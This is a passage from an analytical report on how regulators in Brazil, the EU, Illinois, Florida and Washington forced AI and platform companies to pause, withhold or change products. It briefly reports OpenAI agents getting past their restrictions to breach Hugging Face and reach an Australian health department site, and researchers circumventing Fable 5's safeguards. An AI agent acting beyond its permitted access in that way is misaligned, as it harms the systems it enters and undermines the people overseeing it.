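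Most plausibly, the public scandal and the British and European threats were the main reasons xAI restricted the tools, and the Asian blocks added to the sense that the situation was escalating. Nobody can separate these influences by date, because the two blocks and the Ofcom investigation fell within three days and the refusals appeared on the fourth day. Knowing exactly when the filter went live wouldn't help much either, since xAI could have prepared it earlier and waited.

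X's internal documents could help show how much the two blocks influenced its decision. The Commission ordered X to preserve them on 8 January, before either block. If engineers were already building a worldwide filter for the Grok account by then, Indonesia and Malaysia can at most have sped up its release. If X was planning a European filter until 10 January and a worldwide one only afterwards, the two countries would deserve much more credit than the public evidence now supports.

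## AI products paused or withheld in Brazil and the European Union

Italy, Canada and the countries that blocked Grok acted against products their residents were already using. A provider can avoid such action by launching late, launching without some features, or never launching. These cases get less attention because nobody loses anything they already had, and most don't appear in lists of enforcement actions. Between 2024 and late 2026, Meta and Apple held back AI products from some of their largest markets, while most other countries got them without the delay.

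### Brazil's ban on training with public posts

On 26 June 2024, a new privacy policy let Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, train AI models on Brazilians' public posts. Brazil's data-protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop on 2 July.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* sets out the ANPD's grounds, all under the LGPD, Brazil's general privacy law. Meta relied on "legitimate interest" as its legal basis, as OpenAI had in Italy. The ANPD said that public posts can reveal a person's religion, politics or sexuality, and that legitimate interest isn't a valid basis for using such sensitive data under the LGPD. It also said that people who had posted for their friends years earlier couldn't have expected Meta to use the posts this way, and that Meta hadn't explained how training on children's posts served the children's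 best interests.

The ANPD also compared how Meta treated Brazilians and Europeans. Meta had told EU users about the change by email and in its apps, while Brazilians had to find it in the privacy policy and then go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form. Any small regulator can make the same argument, because a company that has already built a better notice for a larger market can hardly claim that providing one is too difficult, and offering it in one more country costs very little.

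The order threatened a fine of 50,000 reais a day, which the Associated Press (2024) put at $8,820. Meta took in about that much every two seconds in 2024, so the fine can't explain its response. But Brazil had 102 million active Facebook users, and Brazilian courts had blocked WhatsApp several times in 2015 and 2016, so Meta knew that defying the order could get its services blocked.

Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. The ANPD refused on 10 July because Meta had promised improvements without giving dates, but it gave the company five more working days to present a plan. On 30 August it accepted the plan and lifted the ban, which had lasted 59 days. The ban remained for posts by people under 18. Meta agreed to notify users at least 30 days before it began training, shorten the route to the opt-out form and open the form to people without accounts. It also agreed to pseudonymise the data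 by replacing names and similar identifiers. According to Reuters' *Brazil* (2024), the notices began on 3 September.

The ANPD didn't say what should happen to any posts Meta had already used, and it left the question of legitimate interest to an ongoing inspection.

TRPlane reports that Meta also paused its AI assistant in Brazil in response to the order. The order concerned training, so it didn't obviously forbid an assistant trained on other data. Meta may have feared that handling users' requests would cause it more trouble, or it may have wanted Brazilians to notice what they were losing because of the order. The assistant arrived in October 2024, just over a month after the notices began. This timing is consistent with Meta waiting for the 30-day notice period to end, which slightly favours the first explanation.

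### Why Ireland has more weight than its size suggests

Ireland has about 1% of the EU's population, but its Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for Meta, Google, Apple, X and OpenAI, which all have their main European base there. When the DPC gets one of them to stop a practice, the change can protect people across the EU.

The European Data Protection Board can overrule Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Ireland depends on the technology companies the DPC regulates for jobs and much of its corporate tax, which critics say gives the DPC a reason to be lenient.

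### Meta's eleven-month pause in Europe

Meta told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2024 that it planned to train its language models on the public posts of European adults. Silicon Republic reports that the plan was due to take effect on 26 June, the same day as Meta's Brazilian policy. Meta paused the European plan on 14 June, after what *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024) calls "intensive engagement". Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO, had also asked for a pause and got one, according to its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024). Meta still went ahead in Brazil on 26 June.

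The DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion, which the Board issued that December. Meta then revised its plans, and the DPC recommended further changes. The new start date was 27 May 2025, eleven months after the original one. Four days before the new date, a court in Cologne refused to block the training.

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes Meta had made by then. Users got clearer notices, more time to react and a simpler objection form that worked inside the apps in every European jurisdiction. Meta also updated its measures for removing identifying details and for filtering the training data and the model's answers. The form didn't help Americans, whose public posts Meta had been using since 2023, as Human Rights Watch (2024) notes. The filters could protect people elsewhere because the model's weights are shared, but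 only if Meta also applied them to data from outside Europe. The DPC doesn't say whether it did.

Meta had also paused the European launch of its AI products, according to Law360's *Meta Halts AI Tech Debut In EU After Regulatory Backlash* (2024). Meta said that without training on local posts it could offer Europeans only a second-rate assistant. Yet it launched the assistant in the EU in March 2025, two months before it planned to start training on European posts, and said it hadn't used any for the model. Perhaps Meta decided that a second-rate assistant was better than none while competitors were signing up Europeans. The first European version could only chat in text, although Americans could already use the assistant to make images.

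### The posts X deleted

X was less cooperative. On 7 May 2024 it began training Grok on the public posts of people in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, and the DPC said X had refused to stop or to postpone the next version (The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024)). The DPC asked Ireland's High Court for urgent orders, the first time a lead authority had used its power to do so. X called the orders "draconian" and said they would prevent essential functions of the platform, but on 8 August it agreed to suspend its use of the posts.

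On 4 September X made the agreement permanent. It agreed to delete the European posts it had used between 7 May and 1 August and not to process them again. X had some protections in place, but the judge said they had come months after the processing began and hadn't reached all users at once (quoted in Data Protection Commission, 2024).

None of this delayed Grok-2, which xAI released on 13 August, five days after the first agreement. The undertaking covered twelve weeks of posts, and The Irish Times mentions no duty to retrain a model already trained on them. The undertaking also didn't settle whether X could use later posts, and the DPC opened an inquiry into that question in April 2025. In November 2026, the DPC was still pressing X over training data in the Grok Bot case.

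The Meta and X cases suggest that a change to training data doesn't always benefit users everywhere. A social network can sort posts by where the author lives and leave out those from one country. Users everywhere then get the same model, which has barely changed, and only that country's residents gain any privacy. Brazilians were about 3% of Facebook's users, so Meta would have lost little data by leaving out their posts. The effects of a demand to leave out a dangerous kind of document, whoever wrote it, would be harder to confine to one country.

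### Llama licences that exclude Europeans

Meta withheld some of its open-weight Llama models from the EU. In July 2024 it told Axios that it wouldn't release its upcoming multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. The use policy for Llama 3.2, released that September, denied a licence for its multimodal models to individuals living in the EU and companies based there. Llama 4's policy contained the same exclusion in April 2025, which covered every Llama 4 model because all of them were multimodal.

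Both policies made an exception for people who only use a product that contains the models. An American company could build a chatbot on Llama 4 and offer it to Germans, but a German company couldn't. Meta may have wanted other companies to bear the legal risk of supplying the models in Europe. It may also have wanted to put pressure on European governments, since the exclusion hurt developers who could complain to them. A worry that training had broken European law would explain the exception less well, because both chatbots would use the same weights.

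A licence can't stop anyone in Paris from downloading a copy of the files. It mostly deters companies careful enough to ask a lawyer.

### Siri AI on the Mac but not the iPhone

Apple blames its European delays on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that requires the biggest platforms, or "gatekeepers", to give rivals access on equal terms. Apple Intelligence, the company's first set of generative AI features, reached American iPhones in October 2024 (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). According to AppleInsider, it arrived in the EU in March 2025, about five months later. Live Translation for AirPods came to the EU in December 2025, about three months after its release elsewhere.

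On 8 June 2026 Apple announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant, but said it would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU with that year's software (Apple, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, 2026). Users in the EU would get it only on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, which are not subject to the Digital Markets Act's gatekeeper duties (Mayo, *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU*, 2026). Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* reports that the features would not be available in China at all. Apple released the new software on 14 September. By 13 November, the news items on its Apple Intelligence page included new languages for Siri AI but no launch on iPhones in the EU.

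According to Apple, the Commission's reading of the DMA would give any rival assistant nearly unlimited access to a phone, including the power to read messages, make purchases and act inside other apps. Apple fears that attackers could hijack such an assistant. It designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to let rivals use the same features more safely. Apple proposed to launch Siri AI immediately and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

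Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that nothing in the DMA prevented Apple from launching and that the company had simply asked for an 18-month exemption. During that time, he argued, no other assistant would have had an equal chance with iPhone users (ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026)). MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Apple was "simply unable" to develop a compliant solution.

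Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* finds Apple's security argument a little hollow, because Apple is launching Siri AI on the Mac, where outside software already has much freer access. Apple could answer that iPhone owners expect tighter protection than Mac owners do. But Europeans are getting Siri AI on the Mac, which the DMA doesn't cover, and not on the iPhone or iPad, which it does, so translation problems or European privacy law can't explain why those devices are excluded.

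| Product or practice | Law in dispute | Delay | What changed | Did others get the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's training on Brazilian posts | LGPD | 59-day ban | Notices, easier opt-out, no posts by minors | Europeans already had better notices |
| Meta's training on European posts | GDPR | 11 months | Notices, easier objection form, filters | Form only in Europe; filters possibly |
| Meta's AI assistant in the EU | GDPR | About 18 months after the United States | Text chat only at first | No |
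| Training Grok on European posts | GDPR | None for Grok-2 | X deleted 12 weeks of posts | No |
| Multimodal Llama models | None named in the licence | No licence for Europeans | Nothing in the models | Others got the models |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | DMA | About 5 months | None announced | None to get |
| Siri AI on iPhones | DMA | 2 months by mid-November 2026, with no end date | Not launched | Others got Siri AI |

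### Legal uncertainty, unready products and bargaining

Legal uncertainty is a reasonable explanation for Meta's pauses in 2024. Brazil's ANPD hadn't decided whether legitimate interest could justify AI training, and Ireland's DPC asked for a Europe-wide opinion because authorities hadn't agreed on basic questions. Uncertainty explains Apple's delay less well, because Apple knew what the Commission wanted and thought it dangerous.

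Critics who suspect the product wasn't ready are partly right about Apple. The assistant was ready enough for European Macs, but the system for giving rivals safe access wasn't, as Apple more or less admitted when it asked for 18 months.

There are also signs of bargaining. Apple attacked the regulators in a press release on the day it unveiled Siri AI, and Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, found the way Apple announced the delay more remarkable than the delay itself. Notebookcheck accused Apple of pressuring the EU in an article titled *Apple uses Siri AI as anti-EU propaganda, wants to force DMA exemption*. Apple also stopped developers in the EU from testing Siri AI features on iPhones. One developer who sells apps in several countries asked on Apple's developer forum how to test the features for customers elsewhere (*Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers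 targeting Siri AI*). Whatever Apple's reason, the restriction gave European software companies their own grievance. Three weeks after the announcement, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, held talks with Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, that the EU called "constructive" (Reuters, *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook*).

Both explanations can be true, since a company can honestly object to a rule and still use the delay to fight it. Withholding a product also costs a company much less than leaving the market. Suppose Apple would make 100 in profit from a market, including 3 from the new assistant. It weighs the cost of complying against the 3, because it can keep selling phones without the assistant. Even the EU is therefore a small market for many individual features. Apple couldn't leave out the charging port in the same way, and after an EU law on common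 chargers it replaced its own iPhone connector worldwide, as Meyers of the Centre for European Reform notes.

Meyers observes that until recently many companies that threatened to withhold products backed down, and cites OpenAI's statement in May 2023 that it had no plans to leave Europe. He also doubts that every delay does much harm. Meta launched Threads, its rival to X, late in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, with little visible effect on Europeans. A small country is in a weaker position than the EU because a company gives up less by staying away and its chief executive is less likely to travel there for talks.

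### What launch dates can show

Launch records are good evidence of where and when people could use a product. They can also narrow down the cause of a delay when a company treats similar customers differently. Apple's exclusion covers iPhone owners in Ireland but not in the United Kingdom. The two countries share a language, so a lack of language support can't be the reason. Google's Android also falls under the DMA, and Google offers its Gemini assistant on phones in the EU. This suggests that the DMA doesn't rule out a phone assistant, though Android was already more open to outside software than the iPhone.

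A company's stated reason is much weaker evidence, because blaming a law is less embarrassing than admitting that a product isn't finished. Meta called the European pause a "step backwards for European innovation". Three weeks later, according to The Paypers, it also called the Brazilian ban a step backwards for innovation, and in both places it complained of delays in bringing people the benefits of AI. The same complaint may be fair in both places if the laws are similar, but a statement that general is weak evidence of what stopped either launch.

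Launch records also don't show when a regulator improved a product without delaying it. The DPC says that several companies added safeguards before launching in the EU. Companies that don't announce their plans may escape notice too. Ronaldo Lemos, of a Rio de Janeiro think-tank, told the Associated Press that Brazil had punished Meta for being the only big technology company to announce clearly and in advance that it would train on its users' data. He expected others to disclose less in future.

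## Changes forced by American states

Meta and Apple could hold products back from Brazil and Europe because most of their business was elsewhere. An American provider can't escape an American state as easily. Illinois has about 12.7 million people, a little under 4% of the national population. If a provider earns two-thirds of its revenue in the United States, as Anthropic did in 2025, and earns it evenly by population, Illinois supplies about 2.5% of its sales, roughly the same share as the earlier estimate for India. But other American courts will generally enforce an Illinois court's final award of damages, so a company can't avoid paying by keeping its money in California.

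### Illinois's law on face scans

The Biometric Information Privacy Act, which Illinois passed in 2008, requires companies to give written notice and get written consent before they collect a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face. Individuals can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or for their actual losses if those are higher. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that they don't need to show any harm beyond the violation itself. Legislators softened the law in 2024, so that repeated scans of one person by the same method count as a single violation.

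In 2015 Illinois users sued Facebook over a feature that suggested whom to tag in a photo. It compared the faces in new photos with stored templates, which were numerical descriptions of users' faces. The class action covered about 6.9 million people, so Facebook risked damages of at least $6.9 billion, and $34.5 billion if a jury found it reckless. The maximum GDPR fine, 4% of Facebook's 2020 revenue, would have been about $3.4 billion, or about half the minimum damages the company risked in one mid-sized state.

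Facebook offered $550 million in January 2020 and raised the offer to $650 million after the judge questioned whether the first sum was enough. The court approved the settlement in February 2021. It came to about $94 per class member, less than a tenth of the lowest statutory award. Fewer than a quarter of class members filed claims, so those who did received almost $400 each.

On 2 November 2021, Facebook announced that it would shut down its face-recognition system for all users and delete more than a billion templates.

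### Did Illinois cause the shutdown?

Face recognition is unusually hard to restrict by location. Someone in Ohio can upload a photo of a friend from Illinois, and the software has to scan the face before it can tell whose it is. A company that turns the feature off only for Illinois accounts may still scan people from Illinois.

However, the settlement didn't require a shutdown. Facebook had to delete the templates of class members who didn't give fresh consent, but could keep the feature for those who did. It had also run separate versions before, when it turned off face recognition in the EU in 2012 after an audit by the Irish data-protection authority. And it waited about eight months after the court approved the settlement to shut the feature down, a long delay if Illinois was the only reason.

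Facebook also faced other pressure. In 2019 it had agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion in a privacy case that included allegations about face recognition. In the weeks before the shutdown, newspapers published internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. Texas, whose biometric law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, sued three months after the announcement and obtained $1.4 billion. Jerome Pesenti, then Facebook's head of AI, cited public concern about the technology and the lack of clear rules as reasons for the shutdown.

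Illinois probably did more than any other single jurisdiction to convince Meta that the feature wasn't worth keeping, because the state's law set damages for each person whose face was scanned without consent. But Illinois alone is unlikely to have ended face recognition in, say, Japan. Meta's later conduct supports this. In 2024, when it began testing face recognition against scam advertisements that misuse celebrities' pictures, it initially left out Illinois, Texas, the EU, Britain and South Korea. By then it evidently thought it could use face recognition in some places and not others, at least for a narrower purpose.

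Other companies had withheld products from Illinois. Google didn't offer residents a 2018 feature that matched their selfies with museum portraits, and Sony declined to sell its face-recognising robot dog there.

### The narrower Clearview settlement

Clearview AI collected billions of photos from the web and sold police a tool for identifying the people in them. The American Civil Liberties Union sued under the Illinois law in 2020. In a May 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies and individuals access to its database anywhere in the United States. It also agreed not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years.

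The private-sector ban applied nationwide but had a limited effect on Clearview. Two years earlier, the company had told a court that it was cancelling private customers' accounts. Clearview kept its main business, selling to federal agencies and to police in other states, and didn't have to delete everybody's photos. The Illinois act exempts contractors working for state and local government, which gave Clearview a defence for part of that business.

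A separate class action faced a different limit, because Clearview couldn't pay damages on Facebook's scale. In 2025 a judge approved a settlement that instead gave the class 23% of the company, a stake then worth about $52 million. As a result, the people whose photos Clearview had collected would benefit financially if the company grew.

### Illinois's law on AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional. Therapists may still use AI for administrative and some supplementary work. Only the state can collect the penalty, which is at most $10,000 per violation.

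Slingshot AI blocked users in Illinois from its mental-health chatbot, Ash. That September, the Associated Press reported that people there who tried to download the app saw a message urging them to complain to their legislators. Earkick, another such app, stayed available but changed its description of its chatbot from an empathetic counsellor to a chatbot for self-care. Anyone could read the new description, so this change had a wider reach than Ash's block, but the product stayed much the same.

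General chatbots such as ChatGPT also remained available, although many people use them to talk about their mental health. Slingshot complained that the law drove out a specialised product and left those chatbots alone. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the complaint is fair if people in distress switched from its product to a general chatbot.

The biometric law allows face scans with consent, so a company can comply and keep its product. The therapy law forbids the service Ash was made to provide, so Slingshot could comply only by leaving Illinois or selling something else there. It left, as the economic theory predicts for prohibitions. *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Nevada also prohibits AI systems from posing as mental-health providers. If enough states pass similar prohibitions, a developer like Slingshot will have too few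 customers to justify keeping the old version.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida is attempting a much more ambitious approach, using laws that mostly predate chatbots. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. According to his office's press material, prosecutors had reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University a year earlier. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the chatbot had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged illegal activity, as quoted in WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

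On 1 June Florida filed a civil suit against five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* notes that OpenAI was expected to file for a stock-market listing within weeks, which made the timing awkward for the company. Four of the suit's ten counts allege deceptive or unfair trade practices, and the others allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

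The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) argues that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and reliable for almost any task while knowing that it made things up and could encourage self-harm. It also argues that OpenAI could have chosen a safer design and still sold a chatbot. The defendants are all based in California, but Florida says its courts have jurisdiction over them because ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, including tens of thousands under 13.

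Florida law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum would be $200 million. OpenAI could afford that, but Attorney General Uthmeier said the defendants should pay by "opening up their checkbook and changing the program" (Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*).

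The parties first disputed which court would hear the case. The complaint cites the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that requires parental consent before a company collects data from children under 13. OpenAI argued that this made the case federal and moved it to federal court, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida had tried to prevent the move by disclaiming any federal claim and using COPPA only as a standard of fairness under its own law.

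Florida won the latest reported ruling in its suit against OpenAI. The federal court sent the case back to the state court in Highlands County because it had no jurisdiction over the state's consumer-protection claims and federal law did not completely displace them (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)). The ruling decided only which court should hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides particular claims.

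### The injunction Florida wants

On 28 September, after the case returned to state court, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the lawsuit continues. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists Uthmeier's demands. The right-hand column below is an assessment of how OpenAI could comply.

| What OpenAI would have to do | Could it limit the change to Florida? |
|---|---|
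| Develop no new models without independent safety guardrails | No, if the order covers development itself |
| Keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT | Yes, with checks of age and location |
| Collect no data from children under 13 without parental consent | Yes, though COPPA applies nationwide anyway |
| Stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and accuracy | Only partly, because advertising and web pages cross state lines |
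| Make ChatGPT less human-like, including its use of "I" | Yes, with a system instruction |
| Stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged | Yes, unless the habit is too deep in the weights for an instruction to remove |

Florida's evidence for its demand about new models comes largely from OpenAI and its peers. The state cited incidents in which OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got past their restrictions, including a breach of the AI company Hugging Face and unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the state also cited tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic, though most of those examined so far had caused no known harm outside the companies.

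Florida also relied on statements by people in the industry who want governments to be able to slow development. It argued that OpenAI had in effect endorsed the injunction by asking the government to "tie them to the mast". Florida's legal theory is public nuisance, which traditionally covers harms like polluted rivers and blocked roads. The state called OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", according to an Ars Technica report reproduced in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026).

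OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only with more safeguards, so the injunction might have stopped little ongoing work. But OpenAI could end its own pause whenever it was satisfied, while the injunction would have required an outside party to approve the guardrails first. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri did not accept Uthmeier's invitation to support the request. He said safety starts with what companies do themselves, and that OpenAI wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company".

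If a court stopped only OpenAI, its competitors would continue, and some of OpenAI's customers and researchers would move to them. But a state can sue only the companies it has evidence against, and some company has to be sued first.

### A ban in Florida or a change everywhere

Scribner writes that OpenAI could respond to an injunction by changing ChatGPT nationwide, making a version for Florida, or ending some services there. The outcome depends on how a judge words the order.

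If the judge forbade OpenAI to offer new models in Florida without approved guardrails, OpenAI could leave Floridians on an older model and release the new one elsewhere. That would amount to a partial ban in one state, and it would get more painful with every release. If an auditor's approval took two months and cost a few million dollars, OpenAI would probably get it, and every user would then have a model that had passed the review.

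If the judge instead forbids *developing* such models, OpenAI can't comply by leaving Florida, since the work happens in California and users everywhere share the weights. Such an order would necessarily have worldwide effect, and an appeals court would probably be very sceptical of it. The complaint mostly concerns harm to Floridians, and its opening refers to stopping practices "in the State of Florida".

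The narrower order would have better legal support. In 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states. A state can therefore set conditions on sales within its borders even if they force producers elsewhere to change their methods. Chatbot answers may get more legal protection than pork sales, because OpenAI can argue that a rule about what ChatGPT says restricts speech.

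OpenAI has already argued that leaving a state may not help the people in it. In 2025 a man in Hawaii asked a federal court to bar the company from operating there because of future dangers from AI. OpenAI replied that such an order wouldn't remedy the harms he feared (Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025)). This is plainly true of some harms, since an AI agent can break into a water company's computers from anywhere. OpenAI gave this as a reason to deny the order, but Florida could use the same reasoning to ask for an order that reaches beyond its borders.

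### Character.AI and its younger users

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, with a daily limit of two hours in the meantime. They could still make stories and videos with the characters. The company also introduced age checks. It announced the ban for the whole platform and did not mention any state or country, though how well the ban works in each place depends on the age checks there.

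This was a large change to what the product did, and no state had ordered it. A California law on companion chatbots, passed two weeks earlier, required safety protocols and break reminders but let minors keep chatting.

The pressure began with private lawsuits. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case and was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. More families sued in September. By the time of the announcement, Texas was investigating the company and the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from it. Two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before. The company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators.

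No single state brought about the ban on its own. The lawsuits probably mattered most, because they came first and the damages could grow with each new family that sued. The ban also cost the company fairly little, since it said that minors were less than a tenth of its users, and it greatly reduced the company's legal risk. Continuing to serve teenagers in permissive states would have earned little and given future plaintiffs a good argument.

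Other companies have kept their young users and made separate products for them. Scribner reports that OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. California later required companies to alert parents when a child disables a companion chatbot's safety settings.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override state laws, and its Republican leaders have tried. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried and failed to add an override to the annual defence bill.

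On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and it threatened some states' broadband grants. It also called for a federal law to replace state AI rules, except those on child safety. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the immediate effect was to make such laws more expensive to pass and defend.

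In late September 2026, Walker and Lotz still described the federal government as declining to enact guardrails, and Scribner wrote that it could override some state rules. Any override bill still pending in January 2027 will lapse, as will the bills against foreign orders.

Supporters of a federal override argue that complying with fifty sets of rules costs too much, especially for small developers without legal departments, and slows American companies in their competition with China. They also object that voters in Texas have no say over a California law that changes the chatbot they use. People make the same complaint about worldwide court orders, though Texans at least elect members of Congress, which can overrule California.

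Opponents answer that Congress has offered little to replace the state laws it would override. An override could cancel the few binding American rules on AI safety, including California's and New York's laws on frontier models, and leave only companies' voluntary promises. The near-unanimous Senate vote and the suit by Uthmeier, a Republican, show that this objection has support in both parties.

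The patchwork argument is reasonable when states define the same thing in five ways or require five different reports. It is weaker when their rules overlap, because a company can satisfy them all by meeting the strictest one. A federal override of laws written for AI might leave much of the legal risk in place. Florida's suit relies on consumer protection, negligence and nuisance law, which applies to every business, and the Illinois biometric act covers a supermarket's fingerprint scanner as well as Facebook. To remove those risks, Congress would have to give AI companies an immunity that few other industries have, which is much harder to defend in public.

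### What damages and injunctions add

Under the Illinois biometric law, anybody affected can sue, and lawyers will fund the case in the hope of a share of the payout. The lawyers in the Facebook case received $97.5 million. A regulator, by contrast, has to choose its cases, pay its investigators and deal with political pressure. The daily fine that Brazil threatened was trivial for Meta, and Ofcom has struggled to collect its fines.

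Per-person damages also reverse the usual disadvantage of a small market. The total depends on how many residents the company has wronged and how much the law awards each of them, and it can exceed everything the company has ever earned in the state. Leaving the state doesn't cancel what the company already owes. A state can therefore raise the penalty *P* far above the value of its market *M*, which a foreign regulator can't do if its only effective sanction is blocking.

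With an injunction, a judge can order a particular change, ask for proof that the company made it, and punish disobedience as contempt. Before that, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its executives under oath. This evidence might show why a company changed a product, though companies often settle before anyone outside sees the documents.

Lawsuits work best for harms with identifiable victims, such as people whose faces a company scanned or children whose data it collected. They work badly for a disaster that hasn't happened, because nobody can yet show an injury, which is why Florida has to interpret nuisance so broadly. They also do little against a developer with no American assets. A settlement may end a case without improving anything, as when Facebook paid $650 million and was still free to scan the faces of people who agreed.

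Foreign governments can use some of this power by suing in American courts, as British Columbia did in California after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. But they can't write the rule themselves, and have to persuade an American judge under whatever law that court applies.

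## The worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The federal government has the same leverage over American AI providers as the states do, and it also controls what they may export. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for everyone except American citizens and permanent residents. Anthropic couldn't tell which users the order covered, so it switched both models off worldwide. Although the United States is a large jurisdiction, the case shows what can happen when a provider can't apply a rule by location.

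### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying system, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 had strong safeguards against such use and was released to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to trusted partners working on cyber defence.

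Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and then told the treasury secretary. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic didn't, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposing export controls. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

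| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release | The public | Trusted partners |
| 12 June | Export controls | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Partial exemption | No customers | Over 100 American companies and agencies |
| 30 June | End of the controls | No customers yet | The same group |
| 1 July | Return of Fable 5 | The public, worldwide | Approved organisations, with wider access under discussion |

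Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. Customers lost the best tool but could still use the service.

### Why a rule about nationality stopped everyone

The letter required a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could have used geofencing to block access from foreign destinations. It already bans accounts created in unsupported locations, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*.

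But the order also covered people such as a Canadian engineer working in Seattle. Under the "deemed export" doctrine in American law, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. An IP address shows roughly where the engineer is, but neither it nor an American bank card shows citizenship.

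Anthropic had begun asking some users for identity documents before the order, but these checks wouldn't have reliably shown whom the order allowed. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that in most states a driver's licence doesn't show citizenship, and that foreigners on a visa can get one. Accepting only American passports would have shut out permanent residents, whom the order allowed.

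Many requests also come through other companies' software, so Anthropic may know the business customer but not the employee who typed the question. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised these customers to work out which of their foreign staff, contractors and automated tools could access the models.

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality "in real-time". With a few months' notice, it could have asked individuals for proof of status and required businesses to vouch for their staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption of 26 June listed approved organisations and covered their foreign employees too. Anthropic therefore only had to know which customers were on the list. Keeping two versions is fairly easy with a hundred known customers,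 but Anthropic could not have done it in one evening for what it described as hundreds of millions of users.

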